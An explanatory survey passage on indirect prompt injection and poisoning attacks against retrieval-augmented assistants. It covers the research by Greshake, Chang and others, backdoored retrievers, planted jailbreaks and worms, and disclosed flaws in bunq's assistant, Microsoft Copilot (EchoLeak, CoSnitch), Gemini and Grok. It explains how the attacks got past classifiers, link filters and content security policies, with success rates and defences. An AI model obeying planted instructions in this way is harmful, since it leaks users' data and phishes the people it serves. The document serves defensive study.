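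Researchers disagree about whether better detectors would solve the problem. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2025), Xian, Wang and colleagues reported excellent detection rates for their own method in nearly all their tests. However, Zhang and colleagues found in the benchmark of seven defences that those based on detection made a negligible difference to most attacks. Defences that changed the prompt or the retrieval process helped against attacks that cause refusals but offered little protection against false answers. Combined defences did best but only partly stopped the attacks. A detector's score applies to the attacks it was tested on, and an attacker who knows how the detector works can write texts to evade it.

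Retrieving more chunks is a simple way to dilute planted text. This defense depends on the attacker being able to plant only a few texts and on the model giving more weight to the genuine majority. The second condition is doubtful, because when Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 chunks, only about five of them planted, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Longer inputs also make each answer more expensive.

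An ordinary assistant reads all the retrieved passages together, so one persuasive passage can influence how the model treats the others. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. RobustRAG then combines the answers. In one version, it extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from them.

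A simple vote shows what this achieves. Let *g* be the number of retrieved passages that lead to the correct answer and *m* the number of planted ones, and suppose the remaining passages produce no answer. The correct answer wins if

*g* > *m*

In the savings example, two genuine chunks give the correct rate, so one planted chunk would lose the vote two to one, two would tie, and three would win. RobustRAG's actual rules are more elaborate but allow a similar guarantee. For some questions, the operator can prove that the answer will stay correct whatever the attacker writes, as long as the number of planted passages stays below a limit.

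The guarantee depends on that limit and on several genuine passages each containing the answer on its own. PoisonedRAG's usual five planted texts can fill all five places, leaving no genuine passages to count in the vote. The method is also less suitable for questions like those in HotpotQA, where the whole answer may not appear in any single passage, and it requires a separate model call for each passage.

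An operator can make the limit more realistic by using provenance to give one vote to each source instead of each passage. Five planted pages from one website would then share one vote. An attacker would need several sources that appear independent, which is harder to arrange inside a company's document system than on the open web, where anyone can register more websites.

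## Hidden instructions: getting planted text retrieved and obeyed

The documents in the PoisonedRAG experiments changed answers by stating something false. A planted document can do more if it contains an instruction that the model follows. The assistant might recommend a fraudulent website, ask the user for a password or, if it has the tools, send emails and run programs. But the instruction has no effect until the retriever selects the document in response to an ordinary question, and much of the early research assumed this had already happened.

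### The first demonstrations

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. Most researchers then still thought of prompt injection as something a user did to a chatbot.

Their main commercial target was Bing Chat, a search assistant running on GPT-4. With the user's permission, it could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser. The researchers put instructions in a comment in the page's code, which a browser does not display, and Bing Chat followed them. One page told it to find out the user's real name. In a test, a researcher playing the user asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's work. When the researcher claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. It later offered a link with the name encoded in its address. The hidden text had stated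 only the goal, and the model had worked out the conversation itself.

Other hidden text got Bing Chat to announce a fake gift-card prize, summarise search results wrongly and slant its political answers. In test applications the team built on GPT-4, planted instructions made an assistant fetch new instructions from the attacker's server, or save the planted ones to its memory so they took effect again in a later session. An assistant with access to email forwarded the instructions to the user's contacts. The attack was much less reliable against the code-suggestion tool GitHub Copilot, especially in larger programs.

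The researchers reported no success rates for these demonstrations, which used systems that have since been replaced. Retrieval was also easy, because in the Bing Chat tests the user already had the hostile page open, and the test applications returned content that the researchers had prepared. Greshake and colleagues suggested that attackers could use search engine optimisation to get their pages found, but did not test this.

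### Why both steps have to succeed

A question about travel expenses will not normally retrieve an instruction to email everyone in the address book, because the two are unrelated.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways earlier tests avoided the difficulty of getting planted text retrieved. Some put the hostile text in the latest email and had the user ask about the latest email. Others required the user's question to contain special trigger words. When Chang and colleagues planted a plain instruction in eleven standard document collections and asked ordinary questions, the retriever never returned it among the top five results.

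As with any planted document, the attack's success rate is the retrieval rate multiplied by a second rate, which here is the obedience rate, the share of retrieved instructions that the model follows. With 90% retrieval and 40% obedience, the attack succeeds on 36% of questions.

### How the 2026 attack wins retrieval

Chang and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a single item to the corpus, for example by sending an email. The attacker cannot read the other documents or inspect the retriever or the answering model, but knows the target question and can get embeddings of text through the embedding model's public interface.

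The planted item has two parts. The attack fragment *a* carries the instruction, and the trigger fragment *x* is a short string of tokens whose only purpose is to get the item retrieved. For a question *q* and an embedding model *E*, the item enters the top five if

sim( *E*(*q*), *E*(*x* ⊕ *a*) ) > the score of the fifth-best genuine document

PoisonedRAG uses a similar division, but its simpler version copies the question to get the text retrieved. Chang and colleagues search for a better string. Their program draws thousands of random token sequences, scores each one with the embedding model, and keeps the best fifth. It then makes the tokens in those sequences more likely in the next draw, and repeats the process 30 times. The search takes up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost as little as $0.21 per question at commercial prices.

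They tested 100 questions on each of the eleven collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and covered subjects such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. On seven collections, triggers of five to ten tokens achieved near-perfect retrieval. On two harder collections, MS-MARCO and a set of arguments called ArguAna, triggers of about 15 tokens typically achieved retrieval rates above 80%. Copying the question instead achieved only around 20% on ArguAna.

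The attack succeeded more often when the genuine documents matched the question less closely. The size of the collection made no visible difference. In a small medical collection where every attack succeeded, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of about 0.64. On MS-MARCO, the average was 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. This agrees with the finding that extra correct passages weaken PoisonedRAG.

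The search also worked on eight embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. Chang and colleagues describe retrieval on their financial collection as near-perfect for all eight, although in another of their tests on the same collection the rate for OpenAI's model was 80%. An attacker who guesses the wrong embedding model does worse. Triggers built on a small Qwen model worked against OpenAI's model for only 10% of questions, while triggers built on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the eight. Keeping the embedding model secret may therefore help somewhat, unlike in the PoisonedRAG tests, where copying the question worked about as well as knowing the retriever.

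### How often models obeyed

In the simplest test of obedience, the planted text was an instruction to answer "Yes" to everything. Chang and colleagues ran it on eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Vicuna families, and counted only questions the model had not already answered "Yes". The attack success rate was often close to 100%, but it was lower on MS-MARCO, where the retriever selected the planted text less often. Larger models were no safer, and models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable.

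Because a one-word answer is easy to ask for, the researchers also tested email assistants that could search messages, send them and run programs. They used real emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and ten questions that the mailbox's owner might ask. They planted one email for each question and repeated every test five times. The table gives the results for the version that combined the trigger with a copy of the question.

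| What the planted email asked for | Retrieved (GPT-4o) | Succeeded (GPT-4o) | Retrieved (GPT-4o-mini) | Succeeded (GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 100% | 16% | 100% | 4% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 100% | 84% | 100% | 74% |
| Copy the instructions into an outgoing email | 100% | 18% | 100% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 98% | 100% | 84% |
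| Run a program that steals login keys (one agent) | 100% | 2% | 100% | 22% |
| Run the same program (several agents) | 100% | 80% | 100% | 36% |

Because the planted text was almost always retrieved, the success rate depended almost entirely on how often the model obeyed it, which ranged from 2% to 98% for GPT-4o. The model readily completed what looked like routine email work but rarely ran a suspicious program. That caution disappeared when the researchers divided the work among several agents. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the program received only a request from another agent it trusted, not the email that prompted the request.

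The phishing-link task also shows the retrieval and obedience rates separately. When the planted email began with only a copy of the question, the retriever selected it 56% of the time and the attack succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-4o, so the model obeyed in about 68% of the cases where it saw the text. Using the optimised trigger instead raised retrieval to 100% and success to 66%. The obedience rate hardly changed, so almost all of the gain came from retrieval. Copying the question worked poorly partly because these assistants rewrote the user's question before searching.

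Pasting the instruction directly into the model's input underestimated the attack's success rate with GPT-4o and overestimated it with GPT-4o-mini. In the program run by several agents, the pasted instruction succeeded 58% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 80% in the full test, and 54% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 36%. The obedience rate therefore has to be measured with text the system has retrieved, because the trigger and the surrounding documents can affect how the model responds.

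Each figure in the table rests on only ten questions from one mailbox, and both GPT-4o models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would obey. The researchers did not test retrieval systems that combine embedding search with keyword search or re-order results with a second model, and they acknowledge that either could weaken the attack. A string of tokens chosen to exploit one embedding model might get a low score from a re-ranking model that processes the question and passage together. Many deployed assistants, including GOV.UK Chat, re-rank results.

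The defences the researchers tested helped little. Rewording the user's question lowered retrieval of the planted text by less than 10% on most collections, and an attacker who prepared for several wordings recovered the loss. A perplexity filter could distinguish the planted text from genuine documents until the researchers repeated parts of it, which made it more predictable. Hiding random tokens from the embedding model also had little effect, because a few surviving trigger tokens were often enough.

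### HijackRAG: retrieved but not obeyed

An earlier attack, *HIJACKRAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), used a simpler method to get planted text retrieved and put more effort into getting it obeyed. Each planted text combined a copy of the target question, a passage to turn the model's attention away from that question, and an instruction to print a fixed phrase. The second part came from a public competition in which more than 2,800 people had written prompts to override language models.

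The full attack planted five texts for each of 100 questions from each of three collections, and it succeeded on 90–97% of questions across three open models. On Natural Questions, when the copied question was removed, the planted texts never reached the model and the success rate was zero. When the attention-turning passage was removed instead, planted texts filled 99% of the five retrieval slots, but Llama-3-8B obeyed them for only 23% of questions. With all three parts, planted texts still filled 99% of the slots, and the success rate rose to 91%.

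Copying the question worked better in HijackRAG than in the tests by Chang and colleagues. The two teams used different embedding models and similarity measures, and HijackRAG had five chances per question instead of one. Its "black-box" attacker still needs access to the retriever's similarity scores to choose among the attention-turning passages. However, texts prepared for one retriever also worked on others, with success rates of 63–94%.

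Adding more genuine text to the model's input had little effect on the attack's success rate, even when only five of the 50 retrieved passages were planted.

### Tampering with the retriever

Both attacks described so far require the attacker to guess the question. In *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Clop and Teglia (2024) targeted every question on a topic by corrupting the retriever itself.

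Operators often train a retriever further on examples from their own field. Each example pairs a question *q* with a relevant document *d*⁺, and training reduces the loss

−log [ exp(sim(*q*, *d*⁺)) / ( exp(sim(*q*, *d*⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(*q*, *d*⁻)) ) ]

where the sum runs over irrelevant documents *d*⁻. The loss falls as the question moves closer to its own document and further from the others. In the attack, some of the examples pair questions about the chosen topic with a planted document, so the retriever learns that this document is the best match for the whole topic. The document itself needs no trigger, only an instruction.

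One instruction told the assistant to offer a link when someone asked about Alzheimer's disease, and another told it to advertise a meal service when someone asked about nutrition. The researchers compared their attack with simply planting passages that ChatGPT had written about the topic. They tested on a collection of 3,633 medical documents, with five retrieved per question.

| Topic | Method | Retrieved | Succeeded (Llama-3-8B) | Succeeded (Vicuna-7B) |
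|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | Planted documents only | 86% | 86% | 32% |
| Alzheimer's | Tampered retriever | 100% | 99% | 35% |
| Nutrition | Planted documents only | 25% | 25% | 18% |
| Nutrition | Tampered retriever | 97% | 96% | 84% |

Tampering made the most difference for nutrition, a broad topic with no single keyword for the planted passages to match. With Vicuna, it made little difference for the Alzheimer's link, because the retriever already selected the planted text for most questions and the model usually ignored it.

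Retrieving more documents had opposite effects on the two attacks. When the tampered retriever returned ten documents instead of three, the success rate against Vicuna on the Alzheimer's questions fell from 75% to 17%, because the planted document already ranked first and the extra documents diluted it. When documents were planted without tampering in a much larger collection, retrieving twenty results instead of three raised the success rate against Llama-3 from 46% to 88%, because the results included more of the planted text.

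An operator who checked only the retriever's accuracy would not notice the tampering. On ordinary medical questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 33% to 40% after the extra training, whether or not the training data included the attacker's examples. But the attack requires the operator to train on the attacker's data and also admit the planted document to its corpus, so it mainly threatens organisations that use training data from unverified sources. In comparison, anyone who knows an email address can attempt the attack that Chang and colleagues studied.

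### Planted jailbreaks

Some planted text gives the model no task but is meant to make it less likely to refuse a prohibited question that somebody asks separately. *Securing RAG* (2025), a risk assessment framework, calls this an indirect jailbreak and lists it separately from indirect prompt injection, as Mu and colleagues do.

Planted text can get a jailbreak past a check on the user's question. In 2023, Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak but followed the jailbreak when it came from a web page. A filter still removed clear violations as Bing Chat wrote them, but Greshake and colleagues found that the chatbot stayed in its new role for the next questions. An input guardrail that reads only the question also misses jailbreaks in retrieved text. An employee could put a jailbreak in a shared folder and then ask a question that retrieves it, without having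 to guess what someone else will ask. An output guardrail could still block the answer.

*Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) combined a planted jailbreak with specific tasks. An email told the assistant to play a role in which it would answer normally, repeat the instructions in its reply, and add private details from the user's other emails. After storing the email, the recipient's assistant could retrieve it when asked to draft a message. The draft would then carry the instructions and private details to another person, whose assistant would store them in turn. The researchers tested this kind of computer worm on Gemini 1.5 Flash with 2,000 Enron emails, in applications they had built themselves. Because the same text contained both the jailbreak and the tasks, the tests do not show how much the role-play contributed.

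In another experiment they reversed the retrieval problem, with a user as the attacker. The user typed a jailbreak asking for all the retrieved documents, followed by a string that moved the query close to documents the user had not yet seen. With 800 such queries and 20 documents retrieved each time, they extracted 80.6% of a medical chatbot's 1,000 documents. With five documents retrieved each time, they extracted 43.4%, so retrieving fewer documents per query limits what each successful jailbreak reveals.

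Attackers can also tune typed jailbreak strings with retrieved documents already in the prompt. An and colleagues found that these strings worked better than strings tuned on a model without retrieved documents, but lost some of their effect once they became part of the search query.

Planted text may not need to look like a jailbreak. In 2026 experiments by Nawal and colleagues, ordinary web pages about a harmful subject made open models more compliant, even when the pages argued against the act. An attacker could exploit this effect with text that contains no jailbreak wording for a filter to detect. The researchers did not plant their pages in a corpus, so the retrieval rate for such an attack is still unmeasured.

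### What real attackers have tried

The success rates above come from researchers attacking their own copies of systems. There is much less evidence about real attackers, and in 2026 it consisted mainly of hostile text found on public web pages.

Google searched an archive of 2–3 billion pages per month, most of them in English, for hidden instructions and published its findings in April. According to @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026), many of the instructions were pranks, requests to leave the page alone, or attempts to get an assistant to recommend the page owner's business. A small number tried to steal data, but these were crude and often looked like experiments. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. It also found commands to delete a user's files, but thought they were unlikely to work.

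Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reported that the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, we can infer little about the danger to any one assistant from a percentage increase on a small base.

In the same week, the security company Forcepoint reported finding ten sets of planted instructions on live web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one that gave an agent full directions for a $5,000 PayPal payment and another that asked for secret access keys. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and suspected organised tooling, but neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The coverage of both studies mentions no successful attack.

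Attackers hide instructions from human readers by shrinking the text to a single pixel, making it nearly transparent, or placing it in comments and metadata. An operator can strip out much of this hidden text before storing a page, but such cleaning does not remove instructions written in visible text. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) provides a benchmark for testing this cleaning on social web content, which measures both the change in a hostile page's rank and the effect on the final answer.

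The security company Zscaler found attackers trying to get their text retrieved as well as obeyed. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* on websites designed to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. One posed as the download page for a programming library. Its hidden code contained search terms to raise its position in search results, much as a trigger fragment does in a corpus. A block of text positioned off the screen contained instructions for agents to pay a small licence fee.

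Zscaler also looked for victims. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested, so the wallet provides no evidence that an agent had paid. In Zscaler's sandbox, 4 of 26 models made the payment, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instructions could therefore have worked on a real agent that used one of those four models, had a way to pay, and had a reason to visit the page.

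*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are also developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Such tools could make attacks easier to attempt, but their existence does not prove that any attack has succeeded.

A lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that there are none. Scans of public pages can find hostile text, but they do not cover private mailboxes or company documents, and they cannot show which assistants read the text or what those assistants did next. A user may not realise that a bad recommendation came from a planted instruction, and a company that finds such an instruction in its own corpus may not report it.

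## bunq and Microsoft 365 Copilot: assistants turned against their own users

Researchers attack products such as banking apps and company mailboxes to learn what a planted instruction would do inside them, which scans of the public web cannot show. They then report the flaws to the products' makers. In tests of the online bank bunq's assistant and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user asked an ordinary question, and text from a stranger made the assistant answer against the user's interests.

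### A two-cent transfer to a bunq customer

Finn, bunq's AI assistant, answered millions of questions in its first two years, according to a bunq press release (2025). The account of its flaw comes from Blue41, the security firm that tested it and that also sells monitoring for AI assistants. bunq does not appear to have published a statement about the flaw. A later copy of Blue41's page refers only to "a leading European bank" and gives the sum as €0.01 in one place and €0.02 in another.

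*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack that starts with a €0.02 transfer to the target. The attacker writes instructions for the assistant in the transfer's description field. When the target later opens the banking app and asks to see recent transactions, the system fetches the records, including their descriptions, and adds them to the model's input. In the test, the model followed the planted instructions and produced a phishing message that posed as a genuine request from the bank to log in again.

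The planted emails in the experiments by Chang and colleagues had to outscore genuine documents to reach the model, but the transfer did not. A request for recent transactions calls for the newest records, whatever their descriptions contain, so an attacker who has just sent money can expect that transfer to be among them.

The message would also have been hard for a customer to recognise as fraud. People learn to distrust links in emails and open their bank's app instead, but this message appeared in the app, and the assistant could include the customer's real transactions. bunq promotes customers' trust in such assistants, including with a survey headlined *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026).

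The bank already had guardrails. They flagged a crude injection with high confidence, but the testers worded theirs to resemble ordinary transaction data. Read alone, it contained little that a filter could flag. The detectors in the LLMail-Inject competition faced the same problem.

Vissers and Van hamme don't report how many attempts they made, so their demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked. They also don't explain how the message would have collected the customer's login details. They and the bank discussed limiting outgoing links, which suggests that the message contained a link. They also discussed keeping unnecessary descriptions away from the model, separating data from instructions, and watching for unusual answers. Vissers and Van hamme don't specify which of these measures bunq adopted, but they say the two companies checked together that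 the changes had removed the vulnerability.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (August 2026) provides independent evidence that payment descriptions can carry an attack. The firm tested the assistant of its own business bank, which it does not name. The bank's payment references can hold only 140 characters and exclude some symbols that web code needs, so the testers split their text between two one-cent transfers and spelled the symbols out. The assistant joined the pieces and restored the symbols, and the customer's browser then ran the result as code inside the logged-in banking session.

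The code in the test only read the user's email address. Positive Security warns that it could have made other requests to the bank, with multi-factor authentication as the only barrier to emptying the account. To avoid sending too many hostile transfers through a live banking system, the testers typed some of the instructions into the user's question, so the test is stronger evidence about how the bank displayed answers than about how readily its assistant followed instructions in a stranger's transfer.

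### EchoLeak: an email that could carry files out

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from the emails and files they have permission to open. In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending a single email. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

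*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's report. An employee receives an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about their work, the retriever selects the email along with private documents. The model follows the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive details in its input and write them into a web address in its answer.

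A web address can contain other information besides a location. When a browser loads an image, it sends the image's address to the server named in it. If the attacker runs that server and the address ends with a sentence from a confidential contract, the sentence appears in the server's log. The server doesn't have to send back a picture, and the employee would see at most a broken image in the assistant's answer.

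Microsoft had three safeguards that should have prevented this, and each blocked the obvious form of the attack but missed a variant.

A classifier searched incoming text for injected instructions. The attacker worded the email as a request to its human recipient, so it resembled normal business correspondence. The attacker also included an instruction not to mention the email in the answer, which removed the clearest clue to the instructions' source.

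Next, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in an alternative notation that puts the address in a separate part of the text. A link would have leaked the data only if the employee clicked it. However, the attacker could use the same notation for an image, which the chat window loaded automatically.

The last safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a web page may load material. Microsoft's list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address passed to it. The browser sent its request to that service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

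Aim called the fault an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organisation had led the model to use data that the sender of the text had no right to see. In Aim's report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) warned that other RAG chatbots and agents might be open to the same technique. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to open the email or click on anything, but the attack works only when the assistant is asked a question that makes it retrieve the email.

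On the standard severity scale from 0 to 10, Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). According to both records, an attacker needed no account and no action by the user.

Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, about a month before the flaw became public on 11 June. The fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reported Microsoft's statement that attackers had not obtained users' data.

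Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use, not that criminals used it. Microsoft was better placed than anyone else to look for victims, because the stolen data would have passed through its own service, while employees would have had little to report beyond a missing picture.

### Three conditions in both attacks

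In both cases, an outsider could write text that reached the model. The model also had something worth exploiting: private documents at Microsoft, and the customer's account details and the bank's authority at bunq. On the user's screen, the model's answer could load an image in Copilot and probably offer a working link in the banking app.

Commenting on Aim's report under the same title, Willison (2025) calls a similar combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. He had already seen it cause this kind of leak in a dozen products. The bunq attack fits his version less well, because the assistant only had to persuade the customer to hand something over, not send anything out itself. A trusted setting can therefore matter as much as private data.

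The success rate for planted instructions, retrieval multiplied by obedience, therefore needs a further factor:

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed, given retrieval) × P(the answer does damage, given both)

If an attacker controls 36% of the answers and the display blocks nine out of ten harmful ones, the attack does damage on 3.6% of questions, even though the model is no better at resisting injected instructions. Training the model mainly reduces how often it follows those instructions. An operator who rents the model can still change what it reads and how its answers appear.

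### Later flaws that used other routes

Disclosures in 2026 support the first two conditions but show that an attack can also do damage without displaying a link or image.

In January, The Hacker News reported a flaw that the security company Miggo had found in Google's Gemini. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the target asked about their schedule, Gemini read the invitation, created a new calendar event containing a summary of the day's private meetings, and gave the user a harmless reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary. A filter on links and images in the answer would not have stopped this, because the data left through the calendar.

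Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it, but it had already been warned about invitations. In September 2025, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (Schneier, 2025) drew attention to research that demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini assistants through emails, invitations and shared documents. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risks to users. They estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium, and Google deployed some. Miggo's attack a few months later suggests that Google had blocked particular attacks, but that attackers could still pass instructions through the calendar.

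Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a Copilot flaw, made public in August, that attackers could exploit without planting a document. A link opened Copilot with the attacker's request already in the question box and ran it immediately. If the victim had connected an email account, Copilot could search it, put what it found into a web address, and send the data out by fetching that address with its normal ability to read web pages. This was not a zero-click attack, because the victim had to click the link, but closing the tab straight afterwards did not stop it.

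Another part of the same disclosure did use a planted document. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a hostile web page, hidden text on the page could add instructions to Copilot's permanent memory, which carries over between conversations. The user saw a normal summary. The added instructions stayed in force even if the user changed their password, until the user found and deleted them in the memory settings.

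Varonis, a data security company, reported these flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis had seen no sign of real attacks. The United Nations University puts the severity at 8.8 and says that the flaw affected only Copilot Personal, the consumer product. Some press coverage wrongly said it affected Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Grok's developer had not fixed a similar leak when journalists wrote about it that same week. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), a researcher at the company Adversa put encrypted instructions and their decryption key on a web page. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it decrypted the instructions, followed them, and sent the user's data to an address the attacker controlled. A guardrail that scans the incoming page detects only scrambled characters. Malwarebytes'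 *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) explains that Grok decrypted the text with its own code-running tool and might then treat the result as trustworthy internal information.

The developer had known about this since June. It had also dismissed an earlier report that text in a hostile image could make Grok leak a user's name, handle and region through displayed images. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* says the company, then called xAI, closed the report because it saw no practical impact, although three volunteers had each reproduced the leak on their first attempt.

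### Marking where each piece of text came from

A bank's software can identify a transfer's description as text written by the payer, and an email system can identify messages from outside the company. This information is often lost when the system joins everything into one text for the model. Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping it by putting tags around outside content and telling the model never to follow instructions inside the tags.

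Such tags are easy to add and probably make the model follow injected instructions less often, but the model can ignore them, just as it can ignore the role tags that developers already use.

Ordinary code can enforce the labels more strictly. In a forum discussion of the bunq case opened by tvissers (2026), one commenter outlined FIDES, a Microsoft research design that labels each piece of information by whether the system trusts its source and who may see it. The model that plans the work and uses the tools never receives untrusted text. It receives a placeholder instead, and can call a second model, which has few or no tools, to process the text. Code checks the labels before any action and can block it, for example if it would put confidential data into an email to an outside address.

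This could have stopped the Copilot and Gemini leaks if the code also treated loading an image or creating a calendar event as an action. It might not have stopped the bunq attack, because the second model still reads the description and can write a fake login request, which harms the customer as soon as they believe it. To prevent this, the system would also have to label the second model's output as untrusted and restrict what it shows.

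Labels also have to stay with text when it is copied. If an employee pastes a supplier's message into the internal wiki, a label based on the wiki page would mark the supplier's words as trusted.

### Limiting what the model reads together

Blue41's first recommendation is to leave out any field that the user's question does not require, because a model can't follow instructions it never receives. To calculate how much a customer spent in March, an assistant needs the dates and amounts of transactions but not their descriptions. If the customer asks what a payment was for, the assistant needs the description. If the customer asks for a list of recent transactions, the app could display the descriptions beside the assistant's answer without passing them through the model.

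For an office assistant, the equivalent is to keep outside emails and private files in separate inputs. Microsoft's response to EchoLeak reportedly included options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information. For example, to check whether a customer's complaint is consistent with the contract, the model needs to read the customer's email and the contract together.

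The separation also has to last longer than one question. If an assistant reads a stranger's email to answer one question and a salary file to answer the next, both are in the conversation when it writes the second answer. Copilot's memory extends the problem to later conversations, where it can process planted instructions alongside files that the user had not opened when the instructions arrived.

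This remedy follows the rule David C of the NCSC endorsed, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. It protects private data but does less to stop the assistant from deceiving the user. An assistant that saw only the attacker's transfer could still tell the customer to log in again. It would have fewer personal details to make the request convincing, but the message would still appear in the bank's app.

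### Displaying links and images safely

The software that displays an answer can treat all of it as plain text, so that the user sees the characters of a link or image but the browser does not act on them. On the day it acknowledged Positive Security's report, bunq took a similar step and began encoding the web code in answers so that browsers would show it instead of running it. A quick retest suggested that it did this every time.

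Many operators want working links, particularly to the source documents for an answer. They can allow only addresses on an approved list and stop the display from loading any remote image. A safer design never lets the model write addresses. The model picks the number of a retrieved document, and ordinary code adds that document's stored link. An attacker can still influence which document the user opens, but cannot add stolen data to its address.

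In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another image leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This one began when a user clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The image request went to Bing, which was on the list of approved domains, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address from its own servers. EchoLeak had used a Teams service in the same way. Before approving a domain, an operator therefore has to check whether any service there will fetch an address supplied by someone else.

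The attack also depended on timing, because Copilot converted dangerous code in its answers into harmless text only once an answer was complete. Copilot streamed its answers to the screen, so the browser had already requested the image by then. Varonis recommends cleaning the text at the moment of display. Microsoft has patched the flaw. GOV.UK Chat avoids this timing problem because it does not stream its answers.

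None of these controls applies when the assistant contacts the attacker's server itself, as Copilot did in the August case. In ShadowLeak, a similar earlier attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an email with hidden instructions made the tool search a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing the results. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. The researchers reported success in all of their repeated controlled tests. An operator has to restrict which addresses the assistant may fetch as well as which it may display, but an assistant that searches the open web cannot work from a short list of allowed addresses.

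Blue41 also recommends monitoring what the assistant retrieves, writes and does. This can reveal unusual behaviour, such as outside links from an assistant that normally gives none, but an alert may come after the data has leaked. Varonis warns that the requests in its August attack looked the same on the network as Copilot's normal requests for web pages.

Text can also do harm without a link. A message that tells a bunq customer to call a certain number about a suspicious payment contains nothing for a browser to load or a link filter to remove. The bank could block answers that ask for passwords or contain telephone numbers other than its own. To catch other harmful advice, it would have to judge whether the advice was false.

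## LLMail-Inject: an email assistant's defences under public attack

The reports on bunq and Copilot describe attacks that worked, but not how many attempts failed. Microsoft and several academic partners recorded the failures too, in a public contest called LLMail-Inject. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people sent 461,640 emails to a simulated email assistant, and most of the emails were meant to make it act against its user. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes where the attempts failed and how much each defence contributed.

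### One hostile email in the mailbox

The assistant answered questions about a user's mailbox and could send email through a tool, a function that the model calls by writing its name and arguments in a fixed format. The system prompt included an instruction to send an email only when the user clearly asked for one. A contestant wrote a single email, which the organisers placed among invented ones. The contestant won if the assistant sent a particular word to an address the user had never mentioned.

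Two of the four scenarios had no retrieval step. The user asked for a summary of the latest two emails in one and the latest ten in the other, and the hostile email was always among them. In another scenario, the user asked about a named project and a retriever picked the ten most relevant emails. The hardest scenario also used the retriever, and the attack had to steal data by making the assistant find a profit forecast in someone else's email and send it out.

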